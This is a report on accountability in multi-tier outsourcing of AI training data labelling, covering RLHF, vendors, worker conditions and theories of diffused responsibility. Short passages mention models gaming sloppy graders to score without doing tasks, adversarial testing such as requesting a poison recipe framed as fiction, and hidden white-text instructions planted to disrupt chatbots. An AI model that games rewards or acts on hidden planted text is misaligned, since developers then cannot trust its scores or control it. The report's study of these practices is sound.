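# Accountability in the multi-tier outsourcing of AI training data work

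## What is AI training data work, and what would accountability for it mean?

AI training data work, or data work for short, is the paid human labour of collecting, writing, labelling, ranking or checking the data that companies use to train and test AI models. It began before chatbots. More than 50,000 people labelled by hand the 14 million images in ImageNet, the collection used in 2012 to show what deep learning could do (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, *Where does AI come from?*, 2025). The project hired and paid them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where clients post small tasks for strangers to do. Some of the work has since moved into offices. On an Oxford Internet Institute podcast, Ashly Jiju, who works on the university's Fairwork project, described an annotator in Kenya who spends eight hours or more a day at a screen telling cats from tigers and lions, with a daily target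 that the team leader derives from the client's requirements.

The lead firm is the client at the top of the outsourcing chain, which sells the finished model. It seldom employs annotators itself. It buys their labour from a vendor, which may buy it from another vendor or from individual contractors.

Data work supplies only part of what AI models are trained on. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists the public internet, partner organisations, users, human trainers and researchers as sources of data. The company also increasingly uses synthetic data, which models generate. The training text of its model GPT-6 Astra contains more than 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), according to the summary OpenAI published under the EU's AI Act. Paid workers can have written only a tiny fraction of that. Their influence comes from the stage at which their work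 is used. The first and largest stage of training, pre-training, teaches a model to predict the next word, and the resulting model tends to reproduce whatever was in the text, including its objectionable parts. Most of the human judgement enters later, when the developer turns this text predictor into an assistant.

### What data workers do

The simplest task is to write a good answer. A pharmacist might write a reply to a parent who asks whether two children's medicines are safe together, and the model then learns to imitate the reply. Engineers call this supervised fine-tuning. Workers can also record every step of a long task, such as building a spreadsheet from raw figures, for the model to imitate.

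Recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one, so developers ask raters which of two model answers is better and record their choices as preference labels. For *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), annotators read a researcher's goal and two AI-written research plans, then chose the one they preferred.

A preference label records which answer was preferred but not why. A scoring rubric spells out what makes an answer good as a list of separate checks. The handbook for rubric writers in *ARISE-RL* (2026) required each item to be a single statement that someone could verify independently, with an explicit criterion for passing. For a travel plan, an item might be that the total cost stays under the traveller's stated budget. Six in-house colleagues wrote the *ARISE-RL* rubrics, while for *ProfBench* (2025) a vendor recruited 38 people in eight countries, nearly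 half of them with doctorates, who wrote some 15 to 60 criteria for each of 80 professional tasks. Another AI model can then check answers against a rubric thousands of times.

Safety labelling means deciding whether a prompt or an answer is harmful, and it can involve hours of violent or sexual material. The worker's task depends on how the question is worded. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, contrasts "Which best fits company policy?" with a question about whether most people would find an output offensive. Workers apply the company's rules when they answer the first question, but report on public opinion when they answer the second.

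The newest large category is tasks and graders for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from scored attempts. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, gathered accounts from 18 people in this trade. In one of their examples, the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a given city for given dates on a replica of the Airbnb website. A grader, here a short program, checks the answer, and training reinforces whatever the model did on the successful attempts. Their interviewees put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 per task. Graders are hard to write because models find ways to score well without doing the task, and a sloppy grader rewards them for it.

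Workers also test models. In adversarial testing, a worker poses as someone with bad intentions and tries to get the model to break its rules, perhaps by asking for a poison recipe as part of a short story. Other tests measure skill, and the same rubrics can be used for both training and testing. On the 75 prompts that accompany *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), the best model in June 2026 met every criterion on only 40.4% of tasks. The paper also reports that training on expert rubrics produced substantial gains with modest amounts of data, though its leaderboard is on the website of Surge, a vendor that sells data.

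### From a preference label to a model's behaviour

Preference labels influence a model indirectly, through a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Much of the later argument about values depends on how this procedure works. Coyne describes it in four steps.

First, the main model generates two or more answers to a prompt, and workers rank them. Second, if several workers ranked the same answers, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority. Third, the developer uses the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Fourth, the main model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training process adjusts the main model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

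The third step is where human choices turn into numbers. The usual method borrows a formula from statistics, the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(A) for the score of answer A and r(B) for the score of answer B. Then:

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training shifts the scores until the formula assigns high probabilities to the choices that raters made. With enough labels, the reward model can score answers that no person has read. Developers use it so that a few thousand hours of human judgement can steer millions of training examples. In the fourth step, they usually subtract a penalty when the main model drifts far from its starting point, because a model trained only to raise the score will eventually produce strange answers that the reward model overrates.

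Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, trains the main model on the labels without a separate reward model. Rubrics and graders can also work without one, because the checks produce the score. Some developers also use an AI model to produce some of the labels.

Data workers influence the main model only indirectly, through the reward model. One careless label has almost no effect among the many others. But if many raters share a habit, such as preferring long and confident answers, the reward model learns it too, because it cannot distinguish a common habit from good quality.

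"A model's values" here means the stable pattern, resulting from this process, in what a model favours, refuses and treats as important across many conversations. The phrase implies nothing about an inner life. If a model reliably declines to help forge a prescription, and corrects a user's mistake when flattery would please more, those behaviours are among its values. Anthropic says in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that the later stages of training aim for behaviour that matches the values in Claude's constitution, a document that sets out how the model should act. The observed pattern can differ from the written values, and labels, rubrics and graders are among the tools meant to make them match.

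### Why companies buy the work in

Job adverts show that one thing AI companies want from outside is skill. Anthropic's *Program Operations Manager, Human Data*, which was online until June 2026, mentions clinical pharmacists, securities lawyers, physicists and philosophers as external experts whose work "directly shapes what Claude can do and how safely it does it". A lab might need forty securities lawyers one quarter and none the next, so it would make little sense to hire them as employees.

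AI labs also turn to vendors for volume. In its *Data Operations Manager* advert, Anthropic seeks vendor partnerships that can collect technical data "at scale" for RLHF, safety, the use of software tools and longer autonomous tasks. Another of its adverts is for someone to find, evaluate and manage specialised contractors and vendors. A founder in the trade told Barber and Denain that the big data vendors appeal because "they have the guys", meaning that they can staff a project faster than a lab could hire. For workers, this flexibility can mean short-term employment. According to Jiju, outsourcing companies take many workers on only for the length of a project, which is four months in the example given.

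Language also matters, though the evidence for this comes more from researchers than from the companies. Tubaro and colleagues found that French technology firms looked for workers in poorer French-speaking countries such as Madagascar, where about a quarter of the population speaks French. Jiju makes a similar point about the Philippines, India, Kenya and Nigeria, which have many educated, multilingual young people.

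None of these adverts offers cost as a reason, but Tubaro and colleagues put it near the centre. On their account, rich technology firms keep the core work and outsource the rest, which frees them from supervising low-paid workers and setting their wages, while they still impose strict standards on what those workers produce. This is persuasive for picture labelling but fits expert work less well. The vendor's experts for *ProfBench* often earned more per hour than full-time staff in their professions, and Barber and Denain list avoiding the vendors' margins among the reasons labs bring work back in-house, along with secrecy about training priorities. They also cite an estimate from the firm Mechanize that a lab spends around $2,400 of computing on each task during training. At that rate, a cheap but faulty task can easily waste more money than it saved. For expert work, labs seem to be paying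 extra for speed and access.

When a lead firm outsources AI training data work, it still decides what a good answer is, while other companies hire, pay and manage the people who apply its standard. OpenAI's *Program Manager, Human Data* gives OpenAI's own staff the job of writing instructions, defining success criteria and calibrating the trainers, with external vendors between the staff and the trainers.

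### What would count as accountability

People use "accountability" for almost any good behaviour by the powerful. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, compared the word to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower meaning. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which can be a superior, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the European Union, but the actor can be an organisation as well as an official, so the definition applies readily to companies. The definition has also lasted, and *An Interactionist View of Accountability* gives much the same sequence as the usual one.

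Under this definition, a forum need not be the actor's boss or client; it can be a court, for example. Consequences must be possible but not inevitable, and someone other than the forum may impose them, as when an ombudsman exposes a failure and parliament acts on it. Consulting people before a decision is not accountability, because accountability concerns what the actor has already done. Transparency is not enough either, because publishing information does not ensure that any forum will scrutinise it.

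In its system card, Anthropic states that it will work only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay and follow the wellness standards for crowd workers set out in its procurement contracts. This could well make a platform accountable to Anthropic in Bovens's sense, since the platform has a contractual duty and Anthropic can ask questions and take its business elsewhere. For everyone else, the statement is only information, because it names no platform and gives workers and readers no way to question one or trigger any consequence.

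Clients can usually hold data workers accountable more easily than workers can hold the companies above them accountable. During a pilot for *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, the researchers caught an annotator using a chatbot for the task. They added warnings to the guidelines, hid instructions in white text to disrupt any chatbot an annotator pasted the task into, and told the annotation service to enforce a strict ban. The annotator answers to the service, which answers to the client. A worker with a complaint about pay or the material on the screen has no equivalent way to hold either company accountable. Du and Okolo (2025), in *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*, report that subcontracted data workers often lack a clear route for grievances, and that some companies escape blame because nobody has settled which of them is responsible for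 working conditions.

### Three things to answer for

Accountability for how workers are treated would cover pay, hours, dismissal and exposure to disturbing material. The vendor is the obvious party to hold accountable, but the lead firm's requirements influence workers' daily targets, so there is a case for holding it accountable too. They could answer to bodies such as labour courts, inspectorates and unions, and the consequences might be back pay or a fine.

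Accountability for the quality of the data is a separate matter, since badly paid people can produce accurate labels and well-paid experts can cut corners. The forum is mostly the client, which can impose commercial sanctions by rejecting a batch or dropping the vendor. It is less clear how well a client can judge what it buys. Barber and Denain heard that finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work is hard. One researcher wondered how anyone makes sure that contractors are not passing their tasks to a language model.

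The hardest of the three questions is who answers for the model's behaviour, because the people whom a model affects have no contract with the worker or the vendor, and workers can follow a bad guideline perfectly. The answer depends largely on what a label is supposed to be, and Coyne distinguishes three possibilities. Annotators may apply the designers' judgement to cases that the designers have no time to decide. They may supply evidence, as a pharmacist does on whether a dose is safe. Or they may have their own authority, as a representative sample of the public whose decision binds the developer. Coyne thinks it implausible that a lone annotator has this authority, and complains that developers mix the three roles without saying so.

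Responsibility differs in each case. A pharmacist who vouches for a dose is personally accountable for it. A rater who applies a company's policy is accountable only for applying it faithfully, while the company is accountable for the policy itself. OpenAI's own staff write the instructions and calibrate the trainers, so its arrangement looks mostly like the rater's case. If so, the lead firm remains responsible for explaining the model's values, however many companies stand between it and the rater.

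## Who stands between an AI company and the person who labels its data?

Some data workers are employed directly by the AI company. In 2026 Meta drafted some of its own engineers to label data, and *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reported that their 6,500-person unit was in open revolt by June. Most data workers, however, have one or more other companies between them and the AI company, or lead firm. Each contractual step away from the lead firm is a tier. If a lab hires a vendor and the vendor hires a freelance annotator, the vendor is at tier one and the annotator is at tier two.

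### The main vendors

AI companies rarely name their vendors, so outsiders have to compile their own lists. Silva did so in March 2026 for SOMO, a Dutch non-profit that investigates multinational companies, using media reports, trade union statements and company publications. The resulting report, *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, identifies at least 30 intermediaries that supply data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon appeared to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Twenty of the 30 have their headquarters in the United States, though much of the labour happens elsewhere.

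The list is "likely incomplete", as Silva says. Amazon, Google and Meta all refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they used, and when SOMO approached Scale AI, one of the largest vendors, it did not confirm that it worked for Amazon. The figures also count relationships, not hours or dollars, so a vendor with one small project counts the same as one with thousands of people on a flagship model. The study does not cover OpenAI or Anthropic. Still, the list shows that the biggest technology companies buy data work from many vendors at once.

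Some of these vendors are outsourcing firms, which employ workers in their own offices. Others are crowdwork platforms, which give tasks online to people they treat as independent contractors. These two types overlap. Tubaro and colleagues note that Clickworker and Appen, which began as self-service marketplaces, now also recruit, train and supervise teams for particular projects.

### Below the main vendor

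Workers often see a platform's brand name instead of the vendor's name. People who work for the vendor Labelbox sign up to a platform called Alignerr, and Scale AI has recruited through one called Remotasks. A brand owned by the vendor does not add a tier, but it makes the vendor harder to identify, and the vendor's client harder still.

Microsoft owns the Universal Human Relevance System (UHRS), the platform on which its tasks appear, but workers reach it through vendors such as Clickworker, Appen or OneForma, which handle registration, payment and support. *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux et al., 2025), a survey of Egyptian data workers, found that UHRS was the most widely used platform, with 385 respondents who had worked on it. One of them said that pay goes from UHRS to Clickworker, which holds it for 39 days, then to PayPal, and at the start of the following month to the worker's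 card. The survey also found that 120 respondents relied on unofficial intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates to get their money into Egypt. Someone who works on Microsoft's own platform can therefore have to pursue their wages through three other parties.

Cloud companies also act as intermediaries when they sell data work to other firms. Amazon opened Mechanical Turk in 2005, and since 2020 its cloud customers have been able to build human review into their software. They can use the Mechanical Turk workforce, which Amazon puts at more than 500,000 contractors, or choose a vendor from Amazon's marketplace. Google's cloud business offers human evaluation through Labelbox, in which Google invested in 2019 in return for a board seat. Microsoft also recommends labelling vendors in its marketplace. Amazon screens its marketplace vendors for cybersecurity, technical controls and signed non-disclosure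 agreements. Silva found no indication that it screens them for working conditions, though a small company that buys labels this way may reasonably assume that somebody has checked.

Vendors also hire other vendors. Tubaro and colleagues traced one such chain from a worker in France who checked whether a voice assistant had understood its users. The lead firm was an American technology company, and the work came through a Chinese platform. The platform advertised the job on a Japanese website and recruited through a Spanish subcontractor, while another contractor, in Italy, managed the daily work. According to the researchers, companies choose such arrangements for work that is too sensitive for an anonymous marketplace, because they want a trained and flexible workforce while other firms share the liability. A marketplace is usually enough for simple work, such as recording one's voice or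 tagging objects in pictures.

In other chains, the next step down is an office in a poorer country, and finding it can take inside knowledge. For *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa in an Era of Digital*, Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2026) worked with the African Content Moderators Union to draw what they call the first comprehensive map of the industry on the continent. They started from the websites of companies where workers had been employed, and relied on the workers' knowledge because firms change their names and some describe data work only as "call centre services". A person contracted as a "customer service representative" may be labelling data. The team identified 17 firms, ten of them with active operations in Africa, spread across 43 of the continent's 55 countries.

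The map is a good guide to where vendors operate, but its figures for how many people they employ there are not credible. It lists more than three million employees for one company, Africashore. The team found client information for only seven firms, so the map's links between vendors and lead firms are much less complete than its links between vendors and countries. In the accompanying survey of 81 workers, nearly all of them content moderators and most of them in Kenya, 15 people listed Facebook or Meta among the companies they had worked for. Some also listed an outsourcing firm, but four listed only Meta, and the researchers could not confirm who had employed those four.

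The links to clients are clearer in Madagascar, where Tubaro and colleagues interviewed 215 people, 180 of them workers, and observed four data companies in the capital, Antananarivo. Small and medium-sized local firms fill orders that come mainly from France. In one case, people on the outskirts of Antananarivo watched footage from French retail chains to spot suspected shoplifters, while the chains' "smart" cameras were supposed to detect them and alert security guards automatically. These workers were standing in for an AI system rather than training one, but the case shows how completely an outsourcing chain can hide the people at its end. Malagasy workers had employment contracts and steadier pay than platform workers, but their employers were local firms with little money of their own, and payment delays were common.

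Some outsourcing chains continue past the last contract. Researchers found that in Madagascar, people with strong reputations on international platforms accept tasks and share them with relatives and friends, whom they do not officially employ. They work in living rooms and cybercafés. In Venezuela, platform work has become something families and neighbours do together, and some workers use a virtual private network, which disguises a computer's location, to get tasks reserved for other countries. In either case, the platform has a record of an account but may know nothing about the person doing the work.

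### How deep do the chains go?

Only scattered cases document chains of more than two tiers. Silva links each of 30 suppliers directly to a lead firm, and the African map mostly links vendors to countries. Neither study estimates how much work vendors pass on. The French voice-assistant case reaches a third tier if the Spanish, Japanese and Italian companies are all counted as tier two and the worker as tier three. The home operations in Madagascar also reach a third tier, with a platform, an account holder and a cousin or friend. In both cases, the third tier is a person rather than another company.

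There is good evidence that two tiers of firms are normal and that a third sometimes exists, but nobody outside the companies can say how often. The common belief that a long chain of firms sits beneath every AI model is an inference. It could be right, since secrecy would hide such chains, and vendors have obvious reasons to subcontract when a client suddenly needs two hundred Portuguese speakers. But researchers also tend to write up the most complicated chains they find, and expert work may well have shorter ones, because vendors such as Mercor recruit doctors and lawyers themselves.

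### When a client leaves

Even a short chain can leave a vendor with very little power over its client. Silva found vendors that got between 14% and 48% of their revenue from a single client, while the clients spread their work over many vendors. TELUS, an outsourcing firm, lists the loss of major contracts among its business risks and notes that clients may push for lower prices.

People in the United States who worked for Appen on the Google model now called Gemini complained about their pay and organised with the support of the Alphabet Workers Union. Their hourly rate rose from $10 to $14.50. About a year later, in 2024, Google ended the contract, which had supplied around 30% of Appen's revenue. Appen cut its costs by $13.5 million and laid off at least 100 direct employees. The number of contractors who lost work is unknown.

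When Google left, it said it wanted to be more efficient and would move the work to "new suppliers". The sequence of events cannot show whether the raise influenced that decision. The motive hardly mattered to the workers, because they had won the raise from the vendor and lost its benefit when the vendor lost Google as a client.

In June 2025 Meta announced that it would buy 49% of Scale AI. Google quickly said it would stop using Scale, reportedly because it did not want Meta to learn about its strategy and data, and other clients followed. Google's business with Scale was reportedly worth $150 million, or about a fifth of Scale's income. A month later Scale announced that it would cut 14% of its workforce, affecting 200 full-time employees and 500 subcontractors. Scale told SOMO that it was still independent and that no evidence linked the investment to its contributors' earnings or opportunities.

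Silva argues that a company which owns half its supplier can no longer claim to be distant from the supplier's workers. The stake makes it easier for Meta to ask about pay and conditions, but it does not prove that Meta decides them. At least nine other data work companies have taken money from one or more of the five technology companies in the study, so Meta's investment is not unusual. The pattern may be spreading to China. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, describes talks for the model developers Alibaba and Tencent to invest in UniPat, a data vendor less than a year old, at a $2.5 billion valuation.

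### The vendor market in late 2026

Scale was still cutting jobs in early December 2026, when it laid off dozens of people from the team that serves leading AI labs, according to *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026). The company said it was restructuring the team to suit its customers' changing needs.

Among the companies filling the gap, Mercor has grown fastest. It recruits engineers, lawyers, doctors and other experts, and its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, reported in July. In November, its chief executive announced a $750 million funding round at a valuation of $20 billion (Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*), double its valuation in October 2025. Mercor's revenue reached $614 million in the first half of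 2026, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, which relays press reports of a financial document. About 91% of that revenue came from AI model developers, and roughly two-thirds of it went to the contractors. Mercor thus depends on a small group of customers, much as Appen did.

Its rivals include Surge AI, which specialises in preference labels and other expert data, and Handshake AI, which recruits through its academic network. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation* that Snorkel AI raised $350 million in September at a valuation of $3.5 billion. With this much money available, the leading vendors are no longer clearly the weaker party in every negotiation, although a single large customer can still do them serious damage.

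These companies also sell to clients who compete with each other. Foody presents it as an advantage that Mercor uses the same network of experts for AI labs and other businesses. The competing clients may now be in different countries, too. The six largest Chinese AI labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to Forbes reporting cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and hopes to win Chinese developers as clients, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Scale refuses such work. In a post of 5 December, *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*, Fenkell (2026) explains that training data reveals the priorities of the labs that ordered it.

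A break-in at Mercor earlier in the year had already made labs nervous about this. A hacking group planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that developers use to connect their programs to AI services. Nolan (2026) reported that Mercor confirmed a breach and described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected. The extent of the theft is less certain, but a second group, Lapsus$, claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data. Drawing on court filings and the hackers' claims, The Next Web (2026) reported that the stolen data included video interviews and identity documents, and possibly the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 contractors and customers.

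Meta could respond to the breach by pausing its work with Mercor, which it had not resumed by July, whereas the contractors had to go to court. By late April, Mercor faced at least seven class actions, according to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). The attack came through LiteLLM, a kind of supplier that maps of data vendors leave out. Few of the contractors who sent Mercor their passports had probably heard of it.

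### What confidentiality hides

Labs have a sensible reason for secrecy, because a competitor who saw their labelling guidelines could work out what they were trying to improve. But this secrecy can also keep workers from knowing who they are working for. Dias (2026) spent a year mapping data work platforms and reports in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* that job listings very often name no client and give only a short description or a nickname. One project on the TELUS platform, "Spoofy Doo", paid Egyptians $50 to record videos that imitated security-camera footage, and Dias could not establish who wanted them. Another project collected photos and videos of people's passports, driving licences and gun licences, paying Americans $25 and Brazilians $9, without disclosing where the images would go.

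Workers who accept a task often also have to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which can stop them from discussing the work with outsiders. Appen's terms also prohibit workers from discussing confidential information in groups outside its channels. In the African survey, 42 of the 63 people who answered a question about problems at work named strict confidentiality agreements, and 52 named fear of reprisal for speaking up. The union circulated the survey through its own network and most respondents had already lost their jobs, so these shares may be higher than in the industry as a whole. Still, the problem they describe is plausible. Workers will struggle to hold a client accountable if they cannot name it in public, and they cannot do so at all if they never learned its name.

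Not knowing who their work is for can matter to workers for reasons other than pay. Dias cites a Bureau of Investigative Journalism investigation that found that Appen was among the suppliers to a secret US military unit called Big Safari, and that gig workers in Africa had contributed without knowing it. Some of them might have turned the work down had they known.

Clients may know much more about contractors than contractors know about them. BHRRC, which tracks companies' human rights records, reports that lawsuits against Mercor allege it monitored contractors' computers and shared the data with clients. Mercor disputes the claims. If they are true, a lab could learn what was on a contractor's screen while the contractor knew the lab only by a code name.

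It is harder to establish how much lead firms know about the people below their main vendors. They have some knowledge of the risks. Microsoft, in its own assessment of its AI supply chain, identified low wages, unpaid labour and unsafe conditions as risks for data workers, but it could not tell from this general pattern which vendor had underpaid which person.

### One task, down the chain and back

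An invented example shows how information can be lost along an outsourcing chain. Researchers have documented links similar to each one in the example, but the whole chain is longer than most on record.

A lab finds that its assistant has been telling tenants they can stop paying rent until the landlord makes repairs. In many places that could get them evicted. The lab writes a guideline telling raters to prefer answers that ask where the tenant lives before giving legal advice. It sends the guideline to its main vendor with thirty worked examples, but leaves out the complaints that prompted the project because they are confidential, so the vendor doesn't know why the rule exists.

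The vendor calls the project "Copper Kettle" and posts it on its worker platform. To fit a limit of four minutes per comparison, it shortens the guideline to a page. That page leaves out the client's name, the examples and most of the help for difficult cases. The vendor is short of French speakers, so it hires a second vendor, whose project manager translates the page. In the translation, "asks where the tenant lives" becomes "takes the tenant's country into account". A contractor in Antananarivo passes the qualifying test, accepts more comparisons than she has time for, and gives half to her cousin, with a one-sentence instruction to pick the answer that mentions a country.

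The cousin opens a question from a tenant whose boiler is broken and whose rent is "six cent septante euros". Answer A asks which country the tenant lives in, and Answer B explains the rules in France. He picks B, as instructed. He notices that a French tenant would probably have written "soixante-dix" for seventy, and that "septante" with a rent in euros suggests Belgium. The advice in B may therefore be wrong, but the form has no space for comments.

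The label enters the system under the contractor's account, so the record doesn't mention the cousin. The second vendor collects two more labels for the same question from people who read the same translation. Both choose B, and the vendor reports full agreement. The main vendor replaces the account names with numbers to protect privacy, then sends the lab a row with the question, the two answers, the letter B and a score of three out of three. The row doesn't show the translation error or the cousin's doubt, and the perfect score makes the label look like one of the more reliable ones in the batch.

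Each intermediary also keeps part of the lab's payment. If the main vendor, the second vendor and the contractor each kept a third of what they received, the cousin would get about 30 cents of every dollar the lab paid. These shares are also invented, except the first, which is close to the share Mercor keeps.

Months later, the assistant gives a tenant in Brussels confident advice about French law. An engineer at the lab finds the label and asks the main vendor who produced it. The vendor can trace the account number to the contractor if the second vendor still has its records. The cousin could explain what went wrong, but none of the companies has a record of him, and he has never heard of the lab.

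## Why does responsibility get lost when work is subcontracted?

The Brussels tenant in the invented case got bad legal advice even though nobody involved did anything outrageous, and it is hard to say who should answer for it.

### Many hands

Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Thompson (1980) described it in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible. He thought the usual responses, blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole, both distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each individual helped to cause the outcome, and whether they acted freely and knew what they were doing.

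"If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" does not remove a person's responsibility, even though it is often true in an organisation, where people are replaceable. Thompson points out in *Designing Responsibility* (2017) that if this excuse clears one person, it clears all the others in turn, leaving nobody responsible. Ignorance is no excuse either when it is deliberate or negligent. An executive can be responsible for a particular mistake without having foreseen it, as long as mistakes of that kind were likely. By this standard, a vendor that allows four minutes per comparison should expect some raters to skim the guideline.

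Describing the failure narrowly also helps identify who was responsible. Thompson (2014) notes in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that investigators of an oil spill may find nobody who caused the environmental harm as a whole, but may well find who skipped a safety precaution. Likewise, we can say who cut the worked examples from the guideline even if we can't say who misled the tenant. Thompson concedes that this approach has limits, because the individual faults can add up to much less than the harm.

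### From many people to many companies

Thompson's officials worked for one government, so the problem of many hands cannot by itself explain why contracts between companies would make matters worse. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996, as one of four barriers to accountability. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) list the other three as the belief that bugs are unavoidable, the habit of blaming the computer, and the industry's practice of owning software without being liable for what it does.

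Nissenbaum was already writing about software built partly from other firms' components. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that the problem has since grown, because several organisations now produce an AI system together, each controlling its own part. Usually nobody has the authority to make these organisations compare their records, as a manager could with two departments of the same company.

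Each company also knows little about most of the others. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the accountability horizon. A company knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but may know nothing about anyone further away. In the tenant example, the lab might know of the second vendor but would not know of the contractor, let alone her cousin. The paper is mainly about AI services sold through the cloud and discusses labelling only briefly, so applying the idea to data work is partly an analogy. It also doesn't measure how much companies actually know about each other. Such measurements are still scarce, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (November 2026) describes the evidence about which organisations are connected to each other as relatively underdeveloped.

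Responsibility can get lost even when every company cooperates, because the knowledge needed to assign it may not exist in any one place. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) gives the example of software that reads CVs. The software may show no bias when tested alone, yet contribute to discrimination once an employer combines it with another vendor's ranking system and a cut-off score. Each company can believe it complies with the law. New York City tried to solve this by making employers responsible for annual bias audits, but it put no duties on vendors, who could refuse to take part by citing trade secrets. Only 5% of employers posted the required reports. Some of the others may have ignored the law, but even willing employers could not audit systems that vendors would not let them inspect.

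### Control without employment

In what the economist David Weil calls the fissured workplace, an employer's duties pass to the contractor while the lead firm keeps much of the control. Tubaro and colleagues draw on this idea to explain why technology firms outsource. It also explains lost responsibility better than lack of knowledge does when a lab writes the guideline, sets the pace and rejects bad batches, because that lab knows a good deal about the work.

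Subcontracting changes what workers can demand. Tubaro and colleagues argue that outsourced workers contribute to the lead firm's profits but cannot claim a share of them, and that competition among vendors pushes their pay down further. Two people with the same skills can therefore earn different amounts because one works for the lead firm and the other for a vendor. When Meta's engineers objected to being drafted into labelling, they could at least complain to the company that had made the decision. A vendor's employee with the same objection has to take it to a manager who may have no power to change the project.

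### Work that the client cannot see

Economists have another explanation, based on principal-agent theory. A principal pays an agent to do something on its behalf. Hidden action arises when the principal can see the result but not how much care the agent took. In data labeling, for example, a choice made after ten seconds looks the same in the data as one made after four minutes.

The incentive is easy to write down. Suppose that cutting a corner saves a vendor an amount S, the client notices with probability p, and the vendor then loses an amount L. A vendor that cares only about money will cut the corner if

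S > p × L

In a hypothetical case, a vendor saves $20,000 by skipping a second review, and the client has a one-in-ten chance of noticing. The vendor would have to risk losing more than $200,000 for skipping the review to be a bad financial decision. If the whole company is worth $50,000, it cannot lose that much, so no penalty clause will be enough. Better checking would work, because if the client noticed half the time, the loss would only have to be just over $40,000, which the vendor could cover.

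In a subcontracting chain, the main vendor is the lab's agent and the second vendor's principal. It is supposed to check the second vendor's work, but any fault it finds is also a fault in what it sells. Thompson describes a similar conflict at the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate securities the banks wanted to sell, and this business brought in nearly half of Moody's revenue in the year before the collapse. An agency that gave poor ratings risked losing the client. A data vendor that reports its own quality scores has some of the same temptation. Tubaro and colleagues note that monitoring is even harder on large crowdwork marketplaces, because the workers are so numerous and are anonymous.

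### Losing a requirement honestly

Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*. The engineers readily acknowledged that AI systems could cause harm, but usually thought that someone else in the chain should deal with it. This is less calculating than the behavior assumed by principal-agent theory, in which people know their duties and may choose not to fulfill them. One engineer compared himself to a manufacturer of pipe-making equipment whose customer makes gun barrels. Another, who built demonstrations of machine translation, considered biased output the responsibility of the client who would eventually deploy the service.

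Widder and Nafus took the translation engineer's remarks as statements of fact rather than excuses. They trace the attitude partly to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts so that nobody has to understand all of it. Their interviewees were engineers and researchers, not vendor managers or raters, and 27 interviews are too few to show how common the attitude is. Still, a project manager at a labelling vendor could plausibly think the same way about a guideline from elsewhere.

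Requirements can get lost in a chain of subcontractors even when the people in it are conscientious. Suppose a lab requires that anyone who labels messages about suicide can stop at any time and speak to a counsellor, and each tier passes on such requirements intact 90% of the time. After two tiers, 81% of the requirements would remain intact, and after four, about 66% would (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Every company could truthfully report that it passes on 90% of what it receives, yet about a third of the requirements would never reach the worker intact. For 90% to get through four tiers, each tier would have to pass on more than 97%.

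The nine-in-ten figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that the tiers fail independently and that nobody repairs an earlier mistake. Real chains also seem to have two tiers of firms more often than four. A lab can recover much of the loss by asking the workers directly what they were told. If doing so let it catch and fix half of the failures, the four-tier figure would rise from 66% to 83%.

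These explanations are compatible, but they call for different remedies.

| Explanation | What is missing | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | Someone who clearly answers for each decision | Narrow duties, each with a name attached |
| Accountability horizon | Knowledge of companies more than a step or two away | Records that travel with the work |
| Fissured workplace | Employer's duties for the company that sets the terms | Legal duties that follow control |
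| Hidden action | A view of how carefully the agent worked | More checking, or losses large enough to deter |

A public list of vendors would extend the accountability horizon, but it would help much less when a lab already knows its vendors well and owes their workers nothing.

### The case for subcontracting

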